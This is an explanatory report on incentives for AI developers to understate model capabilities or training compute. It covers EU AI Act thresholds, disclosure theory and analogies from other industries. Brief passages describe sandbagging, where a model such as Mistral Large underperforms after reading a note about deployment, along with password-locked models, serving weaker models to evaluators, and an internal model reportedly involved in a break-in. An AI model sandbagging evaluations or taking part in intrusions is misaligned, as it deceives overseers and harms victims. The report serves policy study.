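# Incentives for AI developers to understate capabilities or compute

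## What counts as understating capabilities or compute

An AI developer understates a model's capabilities, or the computation (compute) used to train it, when it leads an audience to believe that either is lower than the developer has reason to think. The audience may be investors, customers, regulators or rival firms, all of whom act on what developers say about their models. Some laws, contracts and company policies attach duties or costs to a high figure, so a developer may gain from a low one. Critics usually suspect developers of exaggerating instead, because a company that appears to be ahead can raise more money and win more customers.

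### Training compute and capability tests

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, which training adjusts as the model processes data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in that process, usually measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of one Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI data centres, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed. At that rate, roughly a thousand of these chips would take a year to reach 10^25 FLOP. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more compute than this carries systemic risk. Real runs need more chips or more time because no chip works at full speed throughout. The largest runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to an estimate that the legal blog Inside Privacy takes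 from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with more than 100 expert contributors.

A capability test, or evaluation, sets a model tasks, such as exam questions, programming jobs or simulated cyberattacks, and scores the results. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that lets people compare models. Bengio and colleagues define capabilities as the tasks a system can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". Testers can change those conditions by giving the model tools, letting it work for longer or training it further on similar tasks, and any of these may raise the score. Researchers call this elicitation. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that enhancements made after the main training run can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. It is therefore impossible to tell from a low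 score alone whether the model or the test was weak. A high score can also mislead, because the test questions may have been in the model's training data.

Compute became a sign of risk and progress because of scaling laws, which are regular relationships between the number of operations used in training and a model's error rate. Models with lower error tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to pose more risk, because people can misuse them for worse things and more people will rely on them. Heim and Koessler stress that none of these links is tight, and call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk. Compute is still a practical measure because a developer can estimate the total before training starts, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model. Capability tests measure risk more directly, but they need a finished model and skilled testers. Heim and Koessler therefore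 want regulators to use compute as a first filter and capability tests to decide which safeguards a model needs.

A developer usually knows more than outsiders about both its models' capabilities and the compute behind them. It holds the training logs and the results of its own tests, including unpublished ones. Leading companies also have internal models more capable than anything the public can use, as Bengio and colleagues point out, and repeating a frontier training run to check a claim would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that companies narrow this gap by publishing the capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance of the models they run only in-house. However, anyone can test a model whose weights are free to download, and outsiders can estimate compute when they know a model's size and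 the amount of data used to train it. Many developers publish neither figure, so outside estimates of their compute are partly guesswork.

### What the developer knew and what the audience believed

The definition refers to what a developer "has reason to think" rather than what it thinks, because the simpler wording would excuse a company that deliberately avoided finding out. If engineers warn that a test is too easy and managers decline to run a harder one, the managers may sincerely believe the low result, but they have reason to doubt it.

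Whether a statement misleads also depends on what its readers will take from it, so even a literally true statement can mislead. A total may deceive a newspaper reader who sees only that figure, but not a regulator who also receives an itemised breakdown and knows what the total leaves out. A developer is responsible for the impressions it could foresee, but it can hardly be blamed when a reader ignores a plain label.

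The definition of understating does not depend on motive, so it is broader than deception, which Bengio and colleagues define as systematically inducing false beliefs in others "in pursuit of some goal". A lab that has the true total in its files but carelessly gives a misleadingly low one has still understated. Evidence about developers' motives is also generally much thinner than evidence about their figures.

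### Five sources of a low figure

A low public figure for capabilities or compute can come from a false statement, a narrow way of counting, silence, weak testing, or a model that really is smaller.

The simplest case is a false statement. If a company's logs show 3 × 10^25 FLOP and it reports 8 × 10^24, it has understated its compute. Where a law requires the report, the company has probably broken that law too.

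Narrow counting is harder to judge, because nobody has settled what belongs in the total. Developers run experiments before the main run, generate artificial training data, and refine the model afterwards. They may also use distillation, training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would count nearly all of this, including the training of the larger "teacher" model, because leaving out the teacher can make a capable model seem to have needed very little compute. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the large initial run, arguing that later refinement usually adds about 1% and that re-measuring after every small change is impractical. Both positions are defensible, so a narrow count is not in itself understating. It becomes so when the developer presents it as the full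 total or gives it to an audience that the developer knows expects the wider count.

Withholding a figure counts as understating it only where the audience will reasonably take the missing figure to be low. Otherwise readers have no number to mislead them, and companies have ordinary reasons to withhold figures, above all to protect trade secrets. Withholding is common. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose and found training compute among the most opaque topics. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the index also changed its questions and its list of companies, so the fall does not measure changes in behaviour alone. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed 6 × 10^23 FLOP in 2024 and gave no figure in 2025. The earlier figure was less than a tenth of the EU threshold, so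 the company is unlikely to have wanted to hide it from a European regulator.

In weak testing, the developer reports a genuine score from a test that was unlikely to find the model's best performance. For example, the testers may have given the model no tools, or allowed one attempt where an attacker would make a hundred. Time and money limit every test, so some weakness is unavoidable. Weak testing counts as understatement when the developer presents the score as a measure of what the model can do but has reason to think a better test would give a higher one.

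A developer that trains a smaller model and accurately reports the compute it used is not understating anything. For example, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, concluded that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, breaking a pattern in which each full generation had used around 100 times more than the last. Legal thresholds can also encourage developers to use less compute. A company that wants to avoid the duties attached to 10^25 FLOP may understate the compute it used, or it may actually use less. Lawmakers might welcome the actual reduction. Heim and Koessler argue that compute thresholds are hard to dodge because, for a given design and training method, less compute generally means a less capable and less risky model.

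A developer can understate a model's capability while reporting its compute accurately. For example, a company might distil a small model from a very strong one and find in its own tests that the small model is nearly as good. If it then cites the small model's modest FLOP count as proof that the model is harmless, it has understated the model's capability.

### Avoision

Some ways of understating capabilities or compute obey the letter of the law but defeat its purpose. Legal scholars call this avoision, a blend of avoidance (lawful) and evasion (unlawful). *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) applies the idea to the EU AI Act. It counts a practice as avoision only if the practice complies with the letter of the law, runs contrary to the law's intent, and is economically rational, for instance because it costs less than compliance would. One precedent it cites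 is a 2001 vehicle that Chrysler brought into the United States as a passenger car to avoid an import tax on light trucks. Chrysler then removed the rear seats so that the vehicle would count as a light truck under more lenient environmental rules.

Yew and colleagues expect developers of general-purpose AI models to use several versions of the same tactic. A developer might engage in "benchmark shopping", choosing tests on which its model looks unremarkable. It might distil a model that falls below the compute threshold from one above it. It might also spread training over so many separate devices that the total compute becomes very hard to measure, which would give it a plausible excuse for not knowing the figure. These are hypotheses. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that in 2025 there was little documentation of avoision under the Act, which was still new, and they use examples from other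 industries to show that such behaviour could plausibly occur.

Yew and colleagues' condition about intent is the one most open to dispute. The AI Act is meant to promote innovation as well as prevent harm, so a company that finds a cheaper way to build a good model can claim to serve one of the Act's purposes. They concede that exploitable loopholes sometimes produce socially useful innovation.

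Benchmark shopping can be both avoision and understating, but either can occur without the other. A false report to a regulator is understating, but it is evasion rather than avoision because it breaks the letter of the law. A company that openly builds just under a threshold may be engaged in avoision without misleading anyone. A company that plays down a model's abilities to calm the public may be understating them in a matter that no law covers.

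### Honest error and sandbagging

A low estimate can also be an honest error. Bengio and colleagues report that developers cannot always predict what a new model will be able to do, and that tests before release do not reliably show how it will behave in use. If a lab tests a model with the best methods available and users later draw out an ability that nobody had found, the lab did not understate the model's capabilities. Nor does a lab understate compute if it makes a reasonable but mistaken estimate for a service it bought from another company, where exact figures are often unavailable. Casper and colleagues would permit such estimates as long as the developer documents them. But once the lab's staff have seen users get a better result from a model, leaving the old claim uncorrected on the lab's website counts as understating.

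The term "sandbagging" has two uses. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it means that models "strategically underperform during evaluations", so the model itself holds back. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) extends this beyond tests to models that withhold effort on work such as security reviews, where a poor result could do harm. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, use the word more broadly for any strategic rather than accidental underperformance in a test, whether the developer or the AI system initiated it. For example, a developer could train a model to give poor answers unless the prompt contains a password. Yew and colleagues compare that to the "defeat devices" Volkswagen fitted to its cars, which cut emissions during official tests.

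It is clearer to distinguish a developer's understating from a model's holding back, because different people are deceived. A developer that rigs its model to fail is understating through the model, since the developer knows the truth and the outside audience does not. When the model itself holds back, the developer may be deceived too. Tice and colleagues told Mistral Large, a language model, to do its best on mathematics questions, but it came across a note in the files warning that it would not be deployed if it did too well. Its performance dropped, though nobody had told it to underperform. A developer that published such a score in good faith would be making an honest error, but it would be understating if it suspected the model of holding back and still presented the score as a fair measure. From here on, "sandbagging" refers to the model's own behaviour.

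### Four invented cases

Suppose a lab spends 6 × 10^24 FLOP on a model's final training run and another 5 × 10^24 on generating artificial data to train it with, then announces that the model "took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train". This is understating, because an ordinary reader would take 6 × 10^24 to be the total and the lab knows it isn't. If the lab had written "final training run only", a specialist would have understood, and the statement would have been narrow but fair. Such an omission is realistic, since final runs can be a small part of a lab's compute spending. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts them at 9.6% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. (These are shares of money. The shares of operations are probably higher, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently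 than final runs do.) The omission would be more serious in a report to the European Commission, because an explanatory recital of the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities to count, and the full 1.1 × 10^25 is above the Act's threshold.

A lab that publishes no figure has not understated anything if its readers are merely left uninformed. But if the law requires every developer above a threshold to notify a regulator, a lab that is above it and sends nothing is understating. The lab can foresee that the regulator will take the missing notification to mean that the model is below the threshold, so its silence has the same effect as a false number.

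The lab that stops testing once its model passes is the hardest of the four cases to judge. A model passes if it scores below the level at which the lab's own safety policy would require stronger safeguards. A lab that fixes a thorough testing programme in advance, completes it and reports the result has done nothing wrong. The problem arises when the lab decides whether to stop based on the result. Suppose the model's true capability is above the level, but the test is noisy enough that 30% of rounds come out below it. A lab that runs one round has a 30% chance of a falsely reassuring result. A lab that adjusts the set-up and tries again after every high score, for up to five independent rounds, has a 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%, chance of getting a pass. If it gets high scores first and then reports only the final round, it has understated the model's capabilities, because the earlier scores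 gave it reason to think the model was more capable. Stopping after one easy test is less serious. It counts as understating if the staff had reason to expect that more effort would raise the score but described the result as the model's limit, and does not if they published the method and said that better elicitation might find more.

Finally, a lab that deliberately trains a model with 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP to stay under 10^25, and reports all of it, is not understating. Whether this is avoision depends on what the lab would have done otherwise. If it had planned a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP and cut it to a fifth, it gave up real capability, and the argument that thresholds are hard to dodge holds. If it had planned 1.01 × 10^25 and trimmed 2%, the model is practically the same but without the legal duties, and all three conditions set by Yew and colleagues are plausibly met. An official who sees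 only the reported number cannot tell these two labs apart, or tell either of them from a lab that used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and left some of it out of its report.

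## When a low figure or silence pays: theory and evidence from other industries

A developer whose planned model would land just above a legal threshold can accept the extra duties, train a smaller model, or understate the compute. Understating pays when

cost avoided > (probability of detection × penalty) + loss from looking weak.

A developer that understates its capabilities or compute avoids the cost of audits and staff, as well as any delay to the launch. If it is caught, the penalty includes fines and lost trust. Even if nobody finds out, it loses sales by looking weak, because some customers believe the low figure and buy from a rival.

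Suppose, with invented numbers, that complying with the duties would cost a developer $20 million, the chance of detection is 10%, the penalty is $100 million, and a low public figure would reduce sales by $15 million. Understating then costs $10 million in expected penalties plus $15 million in sales, so complying is $5 million cheaper. If the chance of detection fell to 5%, the two choices would cost the same. If the developer could instead give the low figure to a regulator in a confidential filing, it would lose no sales, and understating would save $10 million at the original 10% chance of detection. To deter understating, the regulator would then need a detection rate above 20% or a penalty above $200 million.

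Even a public understatement can also pay if it avoids a large enough cost. If the duties delayed the launch by a month, and a month of sales was worth $50 million, the cost avoided would rise to $70 million, which would be enough. But a developer can often choose who sees a figure, while it has little control over how long a legal review takes.

### Why silence should give a firm away

A developer could avoid the penalty for a false statement by publishing nothing. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, showed why silence should fail when the audience thinks carefully about the reasons for it.

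In a simple example, three firms sell products worth $30, $60 and $90. Buyers know these values but not which firm sells which product. If all three stay silent, buyers will offer each the average, $60. The firm with the $90 product can do better by proving its quality. Once it does, the average for the two silent firms is $45, so the firm with the $60 product proves its quality too. Buyers then know the last silent firm has the $30 product. Economists call this process unravelling.

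Grossman found that the argument works even with a single seller. In his example, a seller labels a box that could hold up to 100 apples "at least six". Buyers should conclude that it contains exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. The argument assumes that sellers cannot lie and that proof is free. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* says the first assumption depends on anti-fraud laws strong enough to confine sellers to true statements.

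The reasoning also works in reverse, when the audience favours low values. Suppose three developers have trained models with 2, 8 and 30 × 10^24 FLOP, and a regulator inspects every developer whose expected compute is above 10^25 FLOP. The regulator knows the three totals but not which developer each belongs to. If all three stay silent, the expected total for each is about 1.3 × 10^25, so the regulator inspects them all. The two smaller developers can avoid inspection by proving that they are below the threshold, and an auditor's certificate could prove this without giving an exact figure. The regulator can then infer that the silent developer is the one above the threshold.

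Real developers do not behave this way. Even AI21 Labs, which was far below the EU threshold at its last count, stopped publishing its compute. One reason is that most real regulators are not suspicious like the one in the example. In Milgrom's model, the decision-maker adopts "a strategy of extreme skepticism" and assumes that anything missing is bad news. A regulator that waits for developers to notify it assumes that a silent developer is below the threshold, so small developers gain nothing by proving their size and a large one gains by keeping quiet. Lawmakers could reverse this presumption, but every small developer would then have to file paperwork to show that it was small.

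### Why silence survives

Proof may also be expensive. In 1983, the accounting theorist Robert Verrecchia added a fixed cost of disclosure to the unravelling argument. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* shows that a firm that wants to look valuable then discloses only if its value is at least T, where T minus the cost of disclosure equals the average value of all firms below T. A firm worth exactly T does equally well by disclosing or staying silent.

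Among developers that want to look harmless, those with the riskiest models have the most reason to stay silent. Suppose a model's risk is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100 million, and a regulator imposes a burden equal to its estimate of that risk. If disclosure costs $10 million, developers with a risk above $80 million stay silent. The regulator expects silent developers to average $90 million, so each of them pays that amount. A developer at exactly $80 million would pay the same if it disclosed, $80 million for the burden and $10 million for disclosure. If disclosure costs $30 million, every developer above $40 million stays silent. At $50 million or more, nobody discloses, so the regulator learns nothing from silence.

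An auditor's fee would be small by comparison, but a compute figure can also help rivals work out how a developer built its model. Smith notes that Verrecchia's model is commonly criticized for not making the cost of disclosure depend on what the firm has to disclose. For AI, such a link would probably give the most advanced developer more reason to stay silent, because rivals have the most to learn from it. A developer far below a threshold may need very little reason to stay silent, since the regulator does not suspect it.

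A firm may stay silent even when disclosure is free, if its audience does not know whether it has anything to disclose. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information that would move their share price without affecting future earnings. One of his answers, Smith explains, is that investors cannot tell a manager who is hiding bad news from one who has no news.

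Capability tests fit this explanation well. Suppose a model's danger score is equally likely to be 0, 50 or 100, and there is a 60% chance that the developer has tested it. Developers that find a score of 0 or 50 publish it. The silent group then consists of the 40% that ran no test, whose models average 50, and the 20% that found a score of 100. The regulator's best estimate for a silent developer is about 67, so a developer with a score of 100 looks 33 points less dangerous by hiding it. If the chance of testing rises to 90%, that estimate rises to 87.5 and the benefit of hiding falls to 12.5 points. A law that requires testing therefore makes ignorance a less believable excuse, even before anyone reads the results.

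In this example, developers that really have not tested also receive an estimate of 67, which is worse than their average of 50. A developer therefore does better by testing in private and publishing only a good result than by avoiding the test. Avoiding it becomes attractive only for reasons outside the model, such as fear that a court will later demand the files.

Developers have their own training logs, so ignorance is a weak explanation for their silence about compute. Smith makes a similar point about company earnings, asking how a firm could have no worthwhile information about them, and suggests that disclosure costs are the likelier explanation for silence when managers clearly have the information.

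Milgrom points out that full disclosure depends on the buyer being able to check the statement "I have reported everything I know". A developer can show logs to prove that one training run used 8 × 10^24 FLOP, but it is much harder to prove that there were no other runs. Milgrom also finds that when a buyer has time for only some of the evidence, the seller presents the most favourable pieces. A developer that has 20 test results and wants to look harmless would show a busy regulator the five lowest. The regulator should then assume that the other 15 scores are at least as high as the highest of those five.

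### Claims that two audiences hear

The firms discussed so far each faced one audience, but an AI developer usually wants customers and investors to think its model is strong and regulators to think it is not. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, analysed this kind of conflict for claims that cost nothing to make and that nobody can verify. One of their examples is a firm that wants to look strong to bond raters, to get a high credit rating, and weak to its union, to keep wage demands low. Neither audience would believe such a claim made in private, but both may believe what the firm says in public, because a lie that helps with one audience hurts with the other.

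Whether this works depends on the size of the gains. Suppose a reputation for strength is worth 10 to a developer with a strong model, because customers stay after trying it, and 4 to a developer with a weak model, because many of them leave. Regulation of strong models costs either developer 6. If they could speak to each audience privately, both developers would tell customers that their models are strong and tell the regulator that they are weak, so neither audience would learn anything. If they had to make one public claim, the strong developer would gain 4 by claiming strength and the weak one would lose 2, so both would tell the truth. If a reputation for strength were worth 10 to both, both would claim it publicly, and the audiences would again learn nothing.

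| | Publicly claims a strong model | Publicly claims a weak model | Reveals nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong developer | 10 − 6 = 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Weak developer | 4 − 6 = −2 | 0 | 4 |

The last column assumes that, without further information, customers treat the developer as strong and the regulator treats it as weak. Strong and weak developers then both do best by revealing nothing. Farrell and Gibbons describe a boss with one promotion to offer and two candidates. If the boss wants to keep both, and each would stay for an even chance of promotion, the boss does better by not hinting at who will get it. An AI developer is in a similar position when its reputation attracts customers and its regulator assumes that no notification means no powerful model.

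In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov tested such games in a laboratory and found clear evidence that a second audience changes what senders communicate. The experiment supports the mechanism, but its players exchanged messages under simple, known payoffs, so it cannot show how strong the effect is for a company. The theory fits interviews and launch posts better than legal filings, where a false statement can bring a fine.

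A firm with two audiences may also disclose only middling results. In a 1990 model by Alfred Wagenhofer, which Smith summarises, good news pleases investors but makes another party more likely to do something that harms the firm. Wagenhofer found equilibria in which firms disclose moderate values and withhold both high and low ones. If AI developers behaved this way, a missing benchmark score could be either embarrassingly low or alarmingly high.

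### How a threshold produces bunching

When a law imposes a cost on firms that reach a certain size, some that would have been slightly larger stay just below it. Suppose a firm loses €1,000 × d² a year by being d employees smaller than it would like, and having 50 or more employees costs €25,000 a year. A firm that wants 54 employees would lose €25,000 by staying at 49, so it is indifferent, while firms that want 50 to 53 prefer 49. A chart of firm sizes would show a spike at 49, a gap just above it, and normal numbers further up. If the threshold instead raised the cost of every worker, all the larger firms would shrink somewhat, and there would be fewer firms at every size above the threshold.

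False reports can produce the same spike. In the reported data, a firm with 52 employees that reports 49 looks the same as one that stayed at 49 by turning away three applicants. Researchers can tell the two apart if they have a second record that is harder to manipulate, because only a real reduction appears in both. They can also check whether errors suddenly become more common at the threshold, since careless mistakes should not cluster there.

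### French firms with 49 employees

French law gives firms extra duties when they reach 50 employees, including a works council (an elected body that represents staff) and a profit-sharing scheme. In *Firm size distortions and the productivity distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) estimated the cost of these duties using data on all firms from 1995 to 2007. They modelled how large each firm would be without the rules and fitted the model to the observed sizes. They estimated that the rules had the same effect as a 2.3% tax on labour and that the total loss was 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. A summary from the French central bank gives an implied tax of 3.5% in transport but only 0.8% in business services.

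Studies of this kind mostly relied on the headcounts that employers wrote on their tax forms. In *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) calculated the same headcount from payroll records, which list every employee for social security purposes. Payroll software produces these records automatically, and errors can bring heavy fines. The 2006 tax data had a large spike at 49 employees that was absent from the payroll data for the same year.

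At every size, only 10% to 20% of firms declared a tax figure that matched their payroll records, so the best evidence of intent is the change at the threshold, where the share of firms declaring too few employees jumped from about 50% to 70%. Under-reporting by one employee became much more common at a true size of 50, under-reporting by two became more common at 51, and so on. Each of these errors brings the declared figure to exactly 49, a pattern that random mistakes would not produce.

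The false figures also seem to have worked. The share of firms with a works council in the following year rose from about 25% to 60% once the declared headcount passed 49, but it hardly changed when the full-time-equivalent workforce passed 50, even though the law bases the duty on the full-time-equivalent number. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, explain that an exact count under labour law required details of every contract, which neither workers nor outside unions could obtain, so they had to rely on the public figure. Employers faced no real sanction for getting that figure wrong. In the payoff calculation, the expected penalty was close to zero, while the duties cost tens of thousands of euros.

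Managers also had personal reasons to avoid a works council, which gives employees a say in decisions that managers would otherwise make alone. The firms that under-reported went on to grow about as fast as the others, so the threshold may have barely slowed real growth. Askenazy and colleagues conclude that the cost of the rules may be lower than estimates that assume firms obeyed them. Garicano and colleagues' estimate may therefore not accurately measure how much firms shrink to avoid a threshold.

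French law had several ways to count employees, and definitions are disputed in AI too. People who see only the declared number will also tend to act on it. Cloud providers' bills are a rough equivalent of payroll records, but a developer with its own data centres may hold both sets of records. A cluster of models just under 10^25 FLOP is also harder to look for, because there are far fewer large models than French firms and their compute varies by factors of ten. A leading AI developer also attracts much more attention than a firm with 52 employees.

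### Lower profits during import investigations

Companies can also lower a figure without breaking any rules. In the late 1970s, the accounting researchers Ross Watts and Jerold Zimmerman argued that high profits attract taxes, regulation and public hostility. They therefore expected managers of large firms to prefer accounting methods that make current profits look smaller, an idea known as the political-cost hypothesis.

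In *Earnings Management During Import Relief Investigations* (1991), Jennifer Jones tested whether firms understate their profits when low profits help them. American firms could ask for tariffs or quotas if imports were hurting their industry, and the US International Trade Commission looked at their profits when it judged the harm. Jones studied 23 firms in five industries, including steel, cars and footwear. She looked at accruals, the part of reported profit that does not match cash received or paid in the year. Managers have some freedom over accruals, for example when they estimate how many customers will fail to pay.

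Some accruals are a normal result of running a business, so Jones first estimated what each firm's would usually be:

accruals / A = a(1/A) + b₁(change in revenue / A) + b₂(property, plant and equipment / A) + error

Here A is the firm's total assets at the start of the year. Jones fitted the equation to each firm's earlier years, used it to predict accruals in the investigation year, and treated the difference as the managers' choice. Actual accruals were significantly lower than predicted, so the firms reported less profit than the equation implied.

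The method does not measure intent. Industries that ask for protection are often in real trouble, and a struggling firm may write down unsold stock because it has lost value. Patricia Dechow, Richard Sloan and Amy Sweeney (1995) later found that models of this kind raise too many false alarms for firms with unusually good or bad results. Jones's comparison with earlier years makes the political explanation more credible, but it does not rule out genuine losses.

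Narrow compute counting is probably the closest AI equivalent, because it also relies on honest uncertainty about what to include. Jones argued that the Commission had little reason to correct the profit figures, since consumers would pay for protection through slightly higher prices and few of them would object. An AI regulator with a small technical staff might also accept the number it receives. But outsiders would find it hard to repeat Jones's test on AI developers, because she could predict a normal figure from years of audited accounts, and many developers publish no compute totals at all. Accounting choices also tend to reverse, since a firm that records a loss this year cannot record it again next year, whereas a low compute count needs no later correction.

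### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen obtained falsely low emissions results for years by making its diesel cars run differently during official tests. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's September 2015 notice of violation, their software used steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure to detect a test. It ran the emissions controls fully during the test but cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. The notice covered about 482,000 cars from model years 2009 to 2015, and Volkswagen later acknowledged about 11 million affected cars worldwide.

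Engineers at West Virginia University exposed the gap in 2014 by putting portable equipment in cars and driving them on ordinary roads. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and issued a recall. California's regulator tested the repaired cars and found that emissions were still too high. The company admitted to the software only after regulators made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. In 2017 it pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, and its total costs exceeded €30 billion.

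The penalty turned out to be far larger than the saving, so the managers either expected not to be caught or gave little weight to the consequences. They also lost nothing by reporting a low figure, because Volkswagen advertised its diesels as clean and the number that satisfied regulators also attracted buyers. An AI developer that makes its model look weak in a public test will usually lose some buyers, so it has less reason to cheat in this way unless only the regulator sees the result.

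A developer that runs its models on its own servers could send known evaluators to a weaker version, much as Volkswagen's software lowered emissions when it detected a laboratory test. Evaluators could look for this by repeating their tests through ordinary customer accounts. The results would be harder to interpret than exhaust measurements, because a model's score also depends on how well the tester elicits its capabilities. Evaluators could not make this comparison for a model that the developer uses only in-house, because it has no customer accounts.

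## Legal thresholds based on training compute

AI laws with compute thresholds resemble the French rules for firms with 50 employees, but they count training operations instead of staff. The European Union's threshold is 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), while California and New York use 10^26. A developer that crosses a threshold takes on testing, reporting and security duties, so it may benefit from a compute figure just below it.

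### What changes at 10^25 FLOP in the European Union

The EU's AI Act sets rules for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model that generates text or speech will usually count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP. The company that puts the model on the European market (the "provider") must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The documentation must cover computing resources, so even a provider whose model took far less than 10^25 FLOP to train normally has a compute figure that officials can request.

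Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP matches the most advanced models and therefore poses systemic risk. Article 55 then requires the provider to test the model, including with simulated attacks, and to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. The provider must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware against theft. Some advanced models may reach Europe a few weeks later than other markets while companies do this work, according to *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (Bertuzzi, 2026). For a company with large sales, the delay could cost more than the work.

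Crossing the threshold changes the most for developers of free, open-source models. They may be exempt from keeping the technical documentation and, if they are based outside the EU, from appointing a European representative, but they lose these exemptions above the threshold, where the Article 55 duties also apply. So they have more to gain from reporting low compute than a company that sells access to a closed model. They are also easier to catch, because outsiders can see the size of a downloadable model.

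A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Suppose a lab plans a 90-day run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP at a steady speed. The run will pass the 10^25 threshold on day 30, but the lab knows this when it approves the plan, so the two weeks start then. Heim and Koessler point out that companies estimate compute carefully in advance because large runs are so expensive. A lab that planned to train until the model stopped improving could more plausibly say that it did not know until late that the run would cross the threshold.

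The notification can include an argument that the model does not pose systemic risk, for example because it is less capable than the most advanced models. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end when it informs the provider. If it disagrees, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold. A provider that considers its model harmless can therefore argue this openly instead of hiding compute. But the procedure also gives the provider a reason to understate capabilities, because poor test results help its case. The argument is most believable for a model just above 10^25 FLOP, because the largest training runs have probably used more than ten times that amount.

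The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. A developer that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP, truthfully or not, may therefore still be subject to the duties. A designated provider can ask the Commission to reconsider, but only after six months and with new reasons.

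A provider that breaks these rules faces a fine of up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. Below a turnover of €500 million, the €15 million limit applies, so a start-up with a turnover of €50 million could be fined up to 30% of a year's revenue.

### EU enforcement since August 2026

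The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, examine models, order companies to reduce risks, impose fines and, in serious cases, have a model withdrawn from the market. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments adopted in 2026, postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems but did not affect these powers. After the amendments, the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* still listed the systemic-risk threshold among the parts of the Act that the Commission can change without new legislation.

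The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by the lawyer Mätzler. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55, which implies that the Office also wrote to providers without such models. More than 30 companies received requests, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 about how the law treats unreleased models. The Commission did not publish all their names.

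These requests make silence less useful because the Office no longer has to wait for notifications and can ask providers on both sides of the threshold for their figures. Wilson Sonsini warns that an inaccurate answer can itself lead to a fine. A provider might have blamed a missing notification on an oversight, but it would find it harder to explain a false written reply that way.

Outsiders such as rivals and researchers could help with detection if they had a complete list of the models the Commission had classified as posing systemic risk, because they could ask why a particular model was missing. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 52* requires the Commission to publish such a list and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes its new complaint and whistleblower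 tools but does not mention a list.

Bertuzzi notes that the AI Office has limited staff and competes with private companies for experts. Strong action against American companies could also provoke the US government. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical discussions with providers as its "first tool of choice", with formal powers for cases where discussions are not enough. This approach may suit a company that miscounted its compute through carelessness, but it is less of a threat to one that understated it deliberately, because the company may get a chance to correct the number before the Commission considers a fine.

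The Office also has to deal with recent incidents. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, reports that on 11 September 2026, after incidents involving OpenAI's AI agents, the Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" and raised the possibility of recalling models. Such cases may leave the Office little time to check whether a mid-sized company used 9 or 11 × 10^24 FLOP. The whistleblower tool could be more useful for this, because an engineer who worked on the run can see the logs.

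A developer might also avoid notifying the Commission by keeping a powerful model in-house. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market, which the 虎嗅网 article calls a structural gap. The Commission interprets "placing on the market" more broadly, to include internal use that is essential for providing a product or service to others. If a narrower reading is correct, a developer could lawfully keep a model far above 10^25 FLOP without notifying the Commission. The question became pressing after OpenAI reported that an internal research model had played the broadest confirmed role in a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies not to assume that in-house models are exempt.

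### The American thresholds

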